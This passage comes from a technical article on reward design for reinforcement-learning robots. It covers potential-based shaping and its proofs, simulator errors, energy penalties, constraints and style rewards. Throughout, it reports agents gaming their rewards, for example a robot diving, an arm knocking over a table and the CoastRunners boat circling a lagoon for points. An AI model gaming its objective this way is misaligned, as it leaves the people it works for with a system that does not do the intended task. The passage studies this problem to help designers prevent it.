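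Under these assumptions, the dive is a poor policy even when scored with the faulty measurement. It scores well only in the few steps before the robot hits the floor. Early in training, a learner has little experience of the reward it loses by falling, so it can reinforce the dive for a while before its estimates account for that loss. Smith and colleagues do not report scores for the dive or say whether the same rules for ending an episode already applied, so this explanation is calculated rather than observed.

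Comparing the reward at each time step, as well as the total, is therefore useful. Plotting the measured speed beside the robot's actual progress over the ground would have revealed the fault as soon as the robot fell. From the total scores alone, a researcher could have concluded that the learner only needed more practice.

The faulty measurement could also have rewarded a movement that the robot could keep up for longer than a dive. Suppose that the robot bobs 5 cm above and below its average height three times a second, tipping its nose 20° down as it descends and 20° up as it rises. Both halves of the movement would register as forward motion along the body, so the robot would appear to move forward at about 0.16 m/s on average while making no forward progress.

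Irpan relays another example from a friend who was training a simulated arm to reach a point above a table. The friend had defined the point relative to the table but had not fixed the table to the floor. The arm learned to hit the table hard enough to knock it over, and the target happened to land next to the end of the arm. The distance to the target was correct throughout, but the friend had assumed that only the arm would move.

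### Errors in the simulator

Even a reward that measures the right quantity can produce unintended behaviour if the simulated physics is inaccurate. In *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, Sims (1994) bred simulated creatures for tasks such as swimming and walking by repeatedly copying and mutating the highest scorers. In some runs, creatures grew paddle-like limbs and moved by hitting themselves with them, because the simulator did not conserve momentum properly. Sims warned that this kind of search will inevitably find and exploit any bug that leaks energy, and even rounding errors.

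A simulator calculates motion in short time steps, and this alone can create energy. Consider a weight on a spring with a natural frequency of ω radians per second. The simplest method, explicit Euler, uses the old position x and velocity v to calculate the new ones after a time h:

x ← x + hv

v ← v − hω²x

Substituting these into the formula for the weight's energy shows that each step multiplies it by 1 + h²ω², although the real energy would stay constant. With steps of 5 milliseconds, a weight that oscillates once a second gains 22% more energy per cycle. One that oscillates ten times a second gains 10% per step, which multiplies its energy by 6.6 per cycle. In a simulator with this error, a robot could gain far more energy from rapid vibration than from slow swinging.

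Most of Tassa and colleagues' tasks use a better version of this method, which calculates the new velocity first and uses it to update the position. In the spring example, its energy error stays within limits instead of growing. Shorter steps also make a simulation more stable but require more computing, so Tassa and colleagues had to compromise between stability and speed. They found that learning programs were good at finding the remaining instabilities.

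Escontrela and colleagues attribute their robot's vibration partly to inaccurate simulated physics. They do not identify the inaccuracy, and they considered the motion too violent to try on a real robot, so it is unclear how much of the vibration depended on a simulator error. A real robot might also move forward by vibrating, though this could eventually cause damage.

Comparing two behaviours in one simulator won't detect this problem, because the exploit does earn its reward under that simulator's rules. This is why Ng's procedure starts by trying the policy on the real system. A safer first check is to run the same policy with time steps half as long, or in a different simulator. If its score drops sharply but an ordinary walk's score hardly changes, the policy probably depends on an error in the simulator's physics.

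### Lower scores: a learner that is stuck

The planar cheetah is rewarded for running forwards, but in a training run that Irpan describes, it learned to slide on its back. Running on its feet, the intended behaviour, is much faster and so earns more reward.

Irpan offers a guess at how the cheetah ended up on its back. During random exploration, falling forwards earned more reward than standing still, so the learner reinforced the fall until it happened every time. A single burst of force then produced a backflip and a little more reward, so the learner reinforced that too. Once the cheetah reliably landed on its back, wriggling forwards in that position was easier to discover than getting up and learning to run.

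Each of those changes raised the reward above that of the previous behaviour, which is all the algorithm requires. To switch to running, the cheetah would have to slow down while it turned over, then fall repeatedly while it learned to run. The random variation in its actions rarely continues in one direction long enough for it to get past this stage.

In another of Irpan's examples, a simulated arm had to move its tip to a target. Its random initial settings produced commands close to the maximum in one direction or the other, and it got stuck spinning almost at once. Stopping would have required several suitable actions in a row. If it took ten, and random exploration produced each with a probability of 0.1, the full sequence would occur once in ten billion attempts.

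Learning can also fail when the reward has no loophole to exploit. Irpan ran one algorithm ten times on a pendulum task, changing only the random seed, after fixing the bugs he knew of. The reward rises steadily as the pole approaches the vertical. Seven runs worked and three did not. A balanced pole scores highest under this reward, so the failures came from the learning process.

The result of comparing a program's score with a reference's sometimes depends on how skilled the reference is. In another second-hand account from Irpan, a program learning to navigate a room ended its episodes early by walking out of bounds, for the same reason that a beginner may learn to fall. A skilled navigator might have scored higher than the program and a beginner lower, so only the comparison with the skilled navigator would show that the program was stuck.

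### One hundred training runs

Measuring how often training fails requires repeating it many times, which was impractical for most researchers in 2018. Mania and colleagues could do it because their random search was fast. They chose their settings using three random seeds, then ran each of six walking, running and swimming tasks with 100 new ones. Their policies computed each motor command as a weighted sum of the measurements, with no neural network, so the odd gaits that appeared cannot be peculiar to neural networks.

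Besides hopping on one leg, the humanoid learned to walk backwards or move along in a swirling motion. The reward was based on progress in one direction and didn't specify which way the body faced or how many feet it used. Researchers had seen several of these gaits before, but the large number of runs gave a better idea of how common they were.

It is less certain that these gaits were local optima. Mania and colleagues write that on some unsuccessful seeds the search would have reached a high reward with more time, while on others it settled on locally optimal behaviour. They report that the odd gaits appeared on the seeds that trained slowly, but do not give a final score for each gait. A one-legged hop that eventually earned as much as walking would be tied with it, even if the robot took longer to learn it. Settling the question would require letting each run finish and comparing the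 scores gait by gait.

At these success rates, a designer can also learn little from a few runs. The planar walker succeeds in 20% of runs, so three runs would all fail about half the time, and a designer who saw this might blame the reward. The designer would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success, and could then use that success as the reference for judging the other runs.

Mania and colleagues also found that changing the seed affected success about as much as changing the algorithm's settings. If a designer alters a reward term and the robot then walks in a single run, the new seed may be the reason. The designer could tell whether the new term made a difference by comparing several runs from before and after the change.

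### How common is each cause?

Irpan wrote in 2018 that reward hacking "is the exception" and that poor local optima are much more common. He based this on experience rather than a count of cases. His own failed pendulum runs support the claim, as do the success rates that Mania and colleagues published a month later. Reward hacking may also seem more common than it is because people retell memorable stories, such as the one about the thrown hammer, and usually delete runs that learned nothing.

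Irpan used "reward hacking" for clever solutions that earn more reward than the intended one. That definition leaves out ties, where an unintended behaviour earns the same reward as the intended one. Ties may be the most common problem in writing rewards for walking robots. Escontrela and colleagues say that most of the thirteen style terms in their comparison penalise behaviour that an incomplete reward would otherwise allow. Each of those terms was probably added because a robot had behaved that way or a designer expected it to.

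The two groups of researchers also see different failures. Those who test algorithms on a benchmark take the reward as given and count the runs that fail to reach a high score, while those who build robots change the reward until the motion looks right and mainly notice requirements missing from the reward.

Training has become more reliable since Irpan wrote. In 2022, Smith and colleagues' quadruped learned to walk on flat, solid ground in all four of its training runs, each within about 20 minutes. Much larger simulations have also become routine, which gives a learner more chances to escape a poor local optimum. But these improvements also make the learner more likely to find a high-scoring behaviour that the designer did not want, and they don't favour the intended behaviour when another earns the same reward.

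For ordinary walking, faults in the reward therefore probably cause a larger share of unexpected gaits and postures than before. The twisted waist of Bora's 2026 humanoid looks like the result of one, since it appeared when Bora removed the only penalty on that joint. Learners do still get stuck, though. Huang and colleagues included a penalty for standing still in their 2026 humanoid's reward, although walking perfectly would have earned more than standing even without the penalty.

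## Guiding rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Designers sometimes reward a robot for reaching a target because holding that target is the task itself. *CycleRL* (2026) describes a robot bicycle that has to ride at a commanded speed and heading. It is rewarded at every time step for matching them, and the reward should continue for as long as it does. In other tasks the target is only a guide. For example, a robot arm that had to stack a Lego brick was rewarded for bringing its fingers close to the brick. The fingers aren't meant to stay there, but a reward for every time step near the brick can favour keeping them there.

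Suppose a robot gets a reward of 100 for reaching a goal and 0.6, roughly the value of a Gaussian one width from its target, for each time step it spends near the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying near the goal forever returns 60. Finishing in *n* more steps, with no reward on the way, returns 100 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹. If finishing takes more than 51 steps, or about one second at fifty decisions a second, the robot gets a higher return by never finishing.

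*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies this mistake in a task with three states. A common state gives a reward of 0, an intermediate state gives −1, and the goal beyond it gives a large reward M. After reaching the goal, the agent spends a long time back in the common state. If M is 20 and that wait lasts 100 steps, an agent that keeps returning to the goal averages 0.19 per step. Suppose the designer sets the intermediate state's reward to M/20, or 1, because it leads to the goal. Under this written reward, staying there earns 1 per step, against 0.21 for going on to the goal, so the best policy is to stay, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible.

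### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated bicycle to balance and then to drive to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

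Riding away from the goal was not penalised, so if the reward was proportional to progress, each lap earned as much as riding the circle's diameter, 40 to 100 m, straight towards the goal. With the goal 1,000 m away, 10 to 25 laps would earn as much as the whole journey. Circling earns reward at only about a third (1/π) of the rate of riding straight, so it earns more in total only because it can continue indefinitely. With heavy discounting or a large enough reward at the goal, riding there would have scored higher, and the circling bicycle would have been stuck in a local optimum.

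Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a bicycle moving along a row of four places that leads to a goal worth 100. Each step has a reward of −1, and the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. One step forward and one step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1, so after a little over 200 steps, a bicycle shuttling back and forth has earned more than one that went straight to the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every step away, the pair of steps earns −2, the same as without the added rewards.

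### Paying for the change in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general method, potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a number for each state that is higher in more promising states. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives the ordinary reward, called the base reward here, plus

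F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Take a robot that moves between a far state, where Φ is 0, and a near one, where Φ is 0.6. Moving in pays 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594. Moving out costs 0.6, but this happens one step later, so it counts for 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594. The loop earns exactly nothing.

| Starting from the far state, the robot | Plain bonus of 0.6 per step near the goal | Same Gaussian used as Φ |
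|---|---|---|
| Moves in and straight out again | 0.6 | 0 |
| Repeats this loop forever | 30 | 0 |
| Moves in and stays forever | 60 | 0 |

A robot that reaches the near state and stays there forever gains nothing overall from the guiding reward. It receives 0.594 on arrival, then 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.006 for each step it stays, and the discounted sum of these penalties cancels the 0.594.

Leaving γ out of the formula breaks this balance. The robot then gets 0.6 for moving in and loses nothing by staying. In general, the formula without γ keeps a fraction 1 − γ of the plain bonus, here one hundredth. This is small, but it can still decide between two nearly equal policies. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) lists the missing discount as one reason its rewards, which were written by a language model, are not guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged. It also notes that a one-time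 bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate but can still change which route the learner prefers.

The general proof adds up the shaping rewards over a run. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, discounted once, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and the same happens at every later step. After T steps, the total is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as the run continues. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the starting state does not depend on the policy. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so their ranking does not change. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the proof in this form.

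Klassen gives a second proof, which shows how shaping affects each decision. Let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the largest Q in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives the same equation for Q(s, a) − Φ(s), with F added to the reward. The shaped problem therefore has action values of Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the value of every action in a state, so the best action stays the best.

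The ideal potential is the value function V(s), the return from state s under the best policy. When the designer rewards changes in V, every state in the shaped problem has a value of zero, so the learner can find the best action from the immediate reward alone. Rewarding the level of V instead is dangerous. In the three-state task, Marklund and colleagues showed that mixing even a little of V into the reward can produce the worst possible policy when M is large and the wait is long.

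For the two-legged robot, the designer could keep the speed term as the base reward and use the height term as Φ. The robot would earn about 1, once, for getting up from the floor, and standing still at full height would earn it 0.008 per step instead of the 1.018 it gets from the sum of the two terms. But walking in a crouch at 1 m/s would then be just as good as walking upright. If the designer cares about posture for its own sake, height belongs in the base reward. Turning both terms into potentials would give every policy the same return, leaving no task to learn. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts the two forms for a tracking term. The direct form gives the term's current value as reward at each step, while the potential form rewards improvement.

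### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without knowing more about the task, a designer cannot be sure that any other kind of added reward will leave the best policy unchanged.

Suppose there is no discounting, two routes have the same start and end, and the added reward totals 1 more on the first route than on the second. In a task whose base reward totals 0.5 more on the second route, the added reward reverses the ranking. If the added reward has the same total on all routes with the same start and end, that total depends only on where the robot starts and ends, so the added reward is a difference in potential.

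Many other bonuses may still be safe in a particular task. For example, the plain bonus of 0.6 did no harm when the robot could finish within 51 steps. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, also interprets the result to mean that no other form is safe in every environment, though other forms can be safe under further assumptions.

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, train a classifier to distinguish the steps of successful episodes from those of failed ones, and reward a robot for steps that resemble the successful ones. This reward is not a difference in potential. They prove that it still leads to a policy with the highest chance of success if the same action in the same state always has the same result, because a step that once led to success can then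 do so again. The proof also uses exact counts of past steps, while the working method estimates them with a neural network. Real robots do not meet these conditions exactly, so the support for using the method on them comes from experiments. In one set of experiments, the reward roughly doubled the speed of fine-tuning a model that turns images and instructions into robot commands.

### Episodes that end

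The telescoping proof assumes the run continues forever. If an episode ends after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains, and it depends on where the robot finished. Grześ (2017) gives an example with two end states in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.99, the shaped rewards for entering them are 990 and about 110, so the learner prefers the first, which has the lower original reward. With these potentials, the same happens for any γ above 10/99.

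The remedy is to set Φ to zero in whichever state ends the episode, which cancels the potential the robot has built up. The same state can keep its normal potential in episodes that pass through it. Earlier work suggested setting the last shaping reward to zero instead, but Grześ points out that the same imbalance can then arise one step earlier.

The rule also applies to episodes that stop at a time limit, unless the learner adds an estimate of future reward when time runs out, as in the tests by Reda and colleagues. In that case Φ should keep its normal value, because the estimate already has Φ subtracted from it, and setting Φ to zero would subtract it twice.

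### Learning speed

Potential-based shaping leaves every local optimum in place because it shifts the expected return of all policies equally. It makes no difference to a learner that compares only the total scores of whole episodes, like the random search of Mania and colleagues, because without discounting the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the robot does. In REINFORCE, shaping lowers the return from each state s onward by Φ(s), so a good potential acts as a baseline and makes the updates less noisy.

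According to Bahrpeyma, Wiewiora showed in 2003 that shaping a simple learner that stores a value for each action is equivalent to starting its value estimates at Φ instead of zero. This gives the learner a head start if the potential is good, but a bad potential gives it wrong estimates that it has to correct through experience.

Ng and colleagues report that shaping can substantially shorten learning. In one of their tests, described by Klassen, an agent crosses a grid, receiving a reward of −1 per step, and its moves succeed 80% of the time. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the total reward still to come. In a harder version, the agent has to collect numbered flags in order, so the potential depends on how many flags it has collected. A potential based only on distance to the goal would have encouraged the agent to bypass the flags.

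A Gaussian is often a poor potential because it is flat far from the target, just as it is when used as a plain reward. The guarantee holds for any bounded potential, so the designer can instead use the negative distance to the target, which has a constant slope over the robot's range.

Adding a constant to the potential does not change the best policy, but Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that it can change how well shaping works. They attribute this to the learner's initial value estimates and the size of the base rewards. The running example suggests how. At Φ = 0.6, a robot receives a positive shaping reward only if it raises its potential by more than 0.006 in one step. Where the height term is steepest, that means rising faster than about 10 cm/s. A robot that straightens up more slowly is improving but receives negative shaping rewards, so if its value estimates start at zero, any untried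 action looks better than the one it just took.

Subtracting 1 from the potential raises the shaping reward by 0.01 per step, so that slow improvement is rewarded. However, Φ must still be zero at the end of an episode, so a fall from a low crouch would give a reward of up to 1 as the episode ended. This reward cancels earlier losses in the total, but an agent early in training may first learn that falling is rewarded.

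### CoastRunners: a wrong base reward

Shaping cannot correct a faulty base reward, because the theorem holds for any base reward the designer chooses. The boat race mentioned earlier had a faulty base reward. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Clark and Amodei describe training an agent on the game CoastRunners. They had assumed that the game's score, which comes from hitting targets along the course, would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

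The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use the boat as an example of bad shaping, with the targets as a shaping reward on the way to finishing. On that account, the designer could fix the problem with potential-based shaping, by rewarding finishing directly and the targets only through a potential. In OpenAI's account, however, the target points were the game's own score and therefore the base reward. Adding a potential for progress around the course might have led the boat out of the lagoon early in training, but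 the lagoon would still have been the best place to score. The designer needed a different base reward, such as one for finishing quickly.

### Potentials that change during training

Designers often want to change the guidance as a robot improves. *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Laud and DeJong, 2002) compared fixed shaping, shaping that changes during learning, and no shaping on a simulated two-legged walker, before there was a theorem for changing guidance. It concluded that changing the shaping during learning could greatly improve learning in the right setting.

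Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee to changing potentials in 2012. Bahrpeyma states their form as

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

where k counts the time steps. In practice, the amount that the robot pays on leaving a state must equal the amount credited when it arrived. Suppose that Φ is a Gaussian and the designer narrows it while the robot is in the near state, so that the potential there drops from 0.6 to 0.5. If the robot received credit at 0.6 and pays at 0.5, the loop earns 0.594 − 0.495 = 0.099 instead of nothing.

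This error can arise when a learner stores old steps and trains on them again. The guarantee fails if the calculation uses an old potential for the state the step left and a new one for the state it reached. Recomputing both with the current potential gives valid shaping at that moment, but the learning problem then changes whenever the potential does. Bahrpeyma stresses that the theorem does not cover how these changes affect a neural network, or whether learning gets faster.

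If the potential depends on the learner's own data or value estimates, the guarantee applies to a larger problem whose state includes those data, and Bahrpeyma warns against treating it as a guarantee for the original task. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that interprets images to improve the potential throughout training, and cites the 2012 result as assurance that this introduces no bias towards worse policies. That assurance is too broad if the updates depend on the learner's behaviour or the learner reuses old steps with mismatched potentials.

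Other researchers have tried to let designers add any bonus without changing the best policy. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues published a way to convert any reward into a potential that changes over time in 2015, but Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the conversion could alter the best policy. The potential depends on the action as well as the state. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that a learner with such a potential must add it back when choosing an action, because it no longer lowers all the values in a state equally. Behboudian and colleagues proposed reducing the shaping to zero during training instead. The guarantee then applies to the end of training, so a policy taken from an earlier stage may still reflect the bonus.

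Some newer methods correct the bonus during training. One that Bahrpeyma reviews subtracts every bonus by the end of the episode, so the robot gains nothing overall from collecting them. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* uses the learner's value estimates to adjust the bonus whenever it would make a worse action look better. This also works in tasks without a fixed end, and it retained the benefit of curiosity bonuses in the exploration game Montezuma's Revenge, where earlier corrections did no better than no bonus. Its guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy, which a designer cannot know in advance.

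## Repairs with extra terms, energy costs, limits and recorded motion

Potential-based shaping cannot stop the two-legged robot from hopping, because it shifts the returns of hopping and walking by the same amount. To get the robot to walk instead, the designer has to change the base reward, restrict what the robot may do, or change its training conditions.

### Terms for style

Most designers respond to an unwanted movement by adding a term that penalises it. Escontrela and colleagues list the thirteen style terms they used for comparison with their vibrating quadruped, and the table shows the main ones. Tracking the commanded speed perfectly earns 1 in the same reward.

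| Quantity | Weight | What the term discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical speed, squared | −2 | Bouncing |
| Rate of roll and pitch | −0.05 | Rocking |
| Tilt of the body | −0.01 | Leaning |
| Joint torque | −0.00001 | Straining |
| Joint acceleration | −0.00000025 | Jerking |
| Change of action between steps | −0.01 | Vibrating |
| Contact by parts other than the feet | −1 | Crawling |
| Large contact forces | −1 | Stamping |
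| Time each foot spends in the air | +1 | Shuffling |

The weights are a poor guide to importance because the quantities have different units. A joint acceleration can reach hundreds of radians per second squared, while a tilt stays below 1.

Designers add the last term, a reward for longer steps, to correct a side effect of the speed term. According to *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, a robot rewarded for constant speed tends to take many small steps, which keep its body from surging.

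Taken literally, the printed air-time formula would encourage one-legged hopping, because at every time step it adds up how long each raised foot has been in the air. A robot that held one foot up for a whole 20-second episode would receive an average of 10 per step from that foot, ten times the maximum speed reward. Giving the reward only when a foot lands prevents this, because a foot that never lands adds nothing.

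Kim and colleagues count between 6 and 14 reward terms in five earlier controllers for four-legged robots. Reward functions for humanoids often have 20 or more, according to *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025), and Huang and colleagues (2026) used about 30. A humanoid has more joints than a quadruped, so a speed reward leaves more of its movement unspecified.

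Long lists of reward terms are hard to tune because the terms interact. In a demonstration by Kim and colleagues, raising the penalty on body contact from 1 to 100 made contact rarer, though still too frequent, but increased the speed of sliding feet from 0.96 to 2.10 m/s. Weights tuned for one robot can also fail on another. The same team tuned a twelve-term reward for a quadruped called Raibo and used it on ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy, adjusting only the torque weight for the extra mass. ANYmal C followed commands poorly and moved its hips far from their normal angles because the penalty for doing so was too small for that robot.

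A long list of penalties can also make the total reward negative, so that falling pays. Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, avoid this by using

r = r_task · exp(0.02 · r_aux)

where r_task is the positive tracking reward and r_aux is the negative sum of the style terms. The total is always positive, so ending an episode early never saves the robot anything. Standing still can remain attractive, however. With the running example's speed term, a robot that stands still when commanded to move at 0.5 m/s earns 0.37. A perfect walk earns less than that if its style penalties push the exponential factor below 0.37.

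### Charging for energy

A single charge for energy can replace several style terms, because vibrating, stamping and sliding all waste work. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained a quadruped with the reward

r = −20·|v − v*| − v_y² − ω² − 0.04·P + 20·v*

where v is the forward speed, v* its target, v_y the sideways speed, ω the turning rate and P the mechanical power of the motors (torque times joint speed, summed over twelve motors). The last term is a survival bonus.

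The bonus exactly cancels the speed penalty for a robot that stands still. Below the target speed, the reward for moving straight ahead simplifies to 20v − 0.04P, so standing still earns nothing and each extra 0.1 m/s adds 2 before the energy penalty. This slope continues up to a corner at the target, so slowing down by 0.1 m/s from there raises the reward only if it saves more than 50 W. A Gaussian is flat at its peak, so even a small energy penalty would pull the speed below the target.

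Fu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of three speeds. In simulation, they compared the policies' energy use per metre with that of a model-predictive controller, which plans forces from the equations of motion and follows a gait chosen in advance.

| Target speed | Gait that emerged | Energy per metre, learned | Energy per metre, comparison | Speed of the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
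| 0.375 m/s | Walk | 30.7 | 87.0 | 0.396 m/s |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot | 41.2 | 77.2 | 0.914 m/s |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce | 90.7 | 93.9 | 1.714 m/s |

The learned walk used 65% less energy than the comparison controller, but the learned bounce used only 3% less. The comparison controller does not minimise energy, which partly explains the savings. Forcing that controller to use each gait at a range of speeds gives better evidence for the role of energy. Walking used the least energy at low speeds, trotting at around 0.9 m/s and bouncing above that, which matches the order in which the learned gaits appeared.

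When Fu and colleagues removed the energy term, every policy tapped its feet at high frequency. With the term in place, torque, foot slip, joint speed and changes in action all fell during training, although the reward had no terms for them. But natural gaits also required slightly uneven ground, since every run on perfectly flat ground produced an unnatural and unstable gait even with the energy term.

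An energy penalty also favours standing still early in training. The robot first learned to stand and use little energy, and started to walk only after about 500 of its 15,000 training rounds. A single policy trained on random speeds learned to walk and trot but never to bounce, even at speeds where trotting wasted energy. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning several gaits at once. They taught one policy all three gaits by having it imitate the three single-speed policies at first, then gradually removing the imitation.

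Whether an energy penalty would discourage the two-legged robot from hopping more than from walking depends on how the formula counts power. A 40 kg robot that rises 10 cm in each of two hops per second needs about 78 W for lifting. At the ratio of energy penalty to speed reward that Fu and colleagues used, the penalty for this would be about 0.16 per time step if the speed term were worth 1. But their printed formula counts braking as negative power, so a robot that lowered itself with its motors would cancel much of that penalty. Escontrela and colleagues and Margolis and Agrawal count only positive power when they measure efficiency, and a reward that did the same would penalise every lift. Neither version penalises holding a deep crouch, because a motionless joint does no mechanical work, although a real motor heats up while holding the position.

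### Limits instead of weights

A designer often knows how much of a behaviour is acceptable without knowing what reward weight would produce that amount. Kim and colleagues therefore kept three reward terms and expressed everything else as eleven constraints. Some limit how often an event may happen, such as parts of the body other than the feet touching the ground, which is allowed in at most 2.5% of time steps. Others limit an average, such as the speed at which feet slide, which may average at most 0.2 m/s.

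The learner maximises

J + (1/t) · Σ log(dₖ − Jₖ)

where J is the return, Jₖ is the discounted total of the constrained quantity, dₖ is its limit and t is a constant, set to 100. The slope of each logarithm is 1/(dₖ − Jₖ), so a constraint hardly affects a robot that is well inside its limit and pushes back harder as the margin shrinks. In effect, each constraint has a weight that adjusts itself.

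The logarithm is undefined when a robot exceeds a limit, as an untrained robot will. The algorithm then temporarily moves the limit to just above the robot's current value and tightens it as the robot improves.

Kim and colleagues used this method to train six quadrupeds and one two-legged robot, weighing 11 to 135 kg. The only reward weight they changed between robots was the one for torque, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.03. They also reset several limits, such as the minimum height to which a robot had to lift its feet, which was 5 cm for the smaller quadrupeds and 15 cm for the two-legged robot. An engineer can choose such a limit from the robot's size, which is much easier than guessing a weight.

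They also demonstrated the tuning process on a quadruped that slid its feet, touched the ground with its body and did not trot. Fixing these faults took nine rounds of adjusting weights but three rounds of adding constraints, and the constrained robot ended with a slightly higher speed reward (0.92 against 0.87). These counts are not a general measure of the time saved. They come from one example by the method's inventors, in which the weights started at 1 or 100 and moved mostly by factors of 100, while every constraint had a suitable limit at the first attempt.

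One of the constraints also specifies when each foot should touch the ground, so the trotting gait is the designer's choice and did not emerge from the three rewards.

A constraint can leave its own loopholes. The designer of the two-legged robot might require each foot to be on the ground at least 40% of the time on average. That rules out hopping on one leg throughout, but the robot could still hop on its left leg for a few seconds and then on its right.

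### A score learned from recorded movement

Naturalness is hard to express as either a weight or a limit, but a designer may have recordings of it. Escontrela and colleagues trained a second neural network, called a discriminator, to tell their 4.5 seconds of dog movement from the robot's movement. It looks at two successive states and learns to output 1 for the dog and −1 for the robot. If its output is D, the robot's style reward is

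max(0, 1 − 0.25·(D − 1)²)

The style reward is 1 for movement that the discriminator classifies as the dog's, 0.75 when its output is midway between dog and robot, and 0 for movement that it confidently classifies as the robot's. The discriminator keeps training alongside the policy, so the robot cannot keep getting a high style reward for movement that only an early version misclassified. The style reward had a weight of 0.65 and the tracking reward 0.35.

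| Commanded speed | Speed, style score | Speed, thirteen terms | Energy, style score | Energy, thirteen terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 0.36 | 0.41 | 1.07 | 1.54 |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 1.37 |
| 1.2 m/s | 1.11 | 1.28 | 1.02 | 1.40 |
| 1.6 m/s | 1.52 | 1.67 | 1.12 | 1.41 |

The robot with the style score used 21 to 32% less energy per unit of weight and distance. When the commanded speed jumped from 1 to 2 m/s, it also switched by itself from a pace, in which the legs on one side swing together, to a canter. Escontrela and colleagues suggest that the robot inherited its efficiency from the dog. They did not compare the style score with a direct energy penalty, so it is unclear how much the dog's recorded motion adds to what such a penalty would achieve.

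The robot ran 4 to 10% below the commanded speed. A likely reason is that the clips contain only a few speeds and the style score has almost twice the weight of the tracking reward.

Fu and colleagues object that a gait copied from a recording of an animal may look realistic without being efficient for a robot with different legs and motors. Kim and colleagues object that the robot can learn only movements like those in the data. The robot later followed routes and moved at exact speeds that were not in the dog recording, so it was not limited to copying the movement step by step. But a designer who wanted the robot to climb out of a pit would probably need a recording of a similar movement.

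### Rewarding only the arrival

Adding terms and constraints doesn't remove the original demand for constant speed, which is sometimes the problem. A robot that jumps over a gap has to speed up before take-off and slows down when it lands, and a constant-speed reward penalises both. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin and three co-workers therefore gave a quadruped a target position 1 to 5 m away and six seconds to get there. Its reward for reaching the target was 1/(1 + d²), where d is the remaining distance in metres, and applied only during the last second. Penalties for torque, collisions and abrupt movement applied throughout.

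A robot with plenty of time can reduce these penalties without losing any of the main reward, but a robot rewarded for speed has to trade the main reward against the penalties at every step.

The table shows the hardest terrain of each kind that the robots crossed in at least 95% of attempts.

| Terrain | Speed rewarded | Position rewarded throughout | Position rewarded in the last second |
|---|---|---|---|
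| Stairs, height of step | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |
| Random steps, height | 0.14 m | 0.16 m | 0.20 m |
| Gap, width | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.2 m |
| Pit, depth | 0.1 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |
| Obstacles, length | 0.35 m | failed | 0.85 m |

Rewarding position at every step makes the robot hurry and penalizes detours, which may explain the results in the middle column. The obstacle test put the speed-rewarded robot at a disadvantage because its command was to go straight ahead, while the others could plan a way round. The stairs and slopes give a fairer comparison, and the robot trained with the late reward did best there too. At low speeds, it also needed less torque than the speed-rewarded robot.

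Relaxing the demand caused new faults. Besides waiting until the last moment, the robot learned to jump or lean towards its target just before the episode ended, which would have made a real robot crash. Keeping the reward active for a full second forced it to stop at the target in a stable position. In each training run, the robot also came to favour one walking direction, which varied between runs, and it turned round rather than walk any other way. The designers did not solve this problem.

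Training also became less reliable, and changing the random seed could make a run fail. The designers doubled the amount of experience per update, shortened the episodes, and added a temporary reward for moving towards the target. They removed this temporary reward once the robot earned half the maximum reward for arriving. The final reward is therefore a simpler description of the desired behaviour, but training the robot is no simpler.

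### Gait as a command

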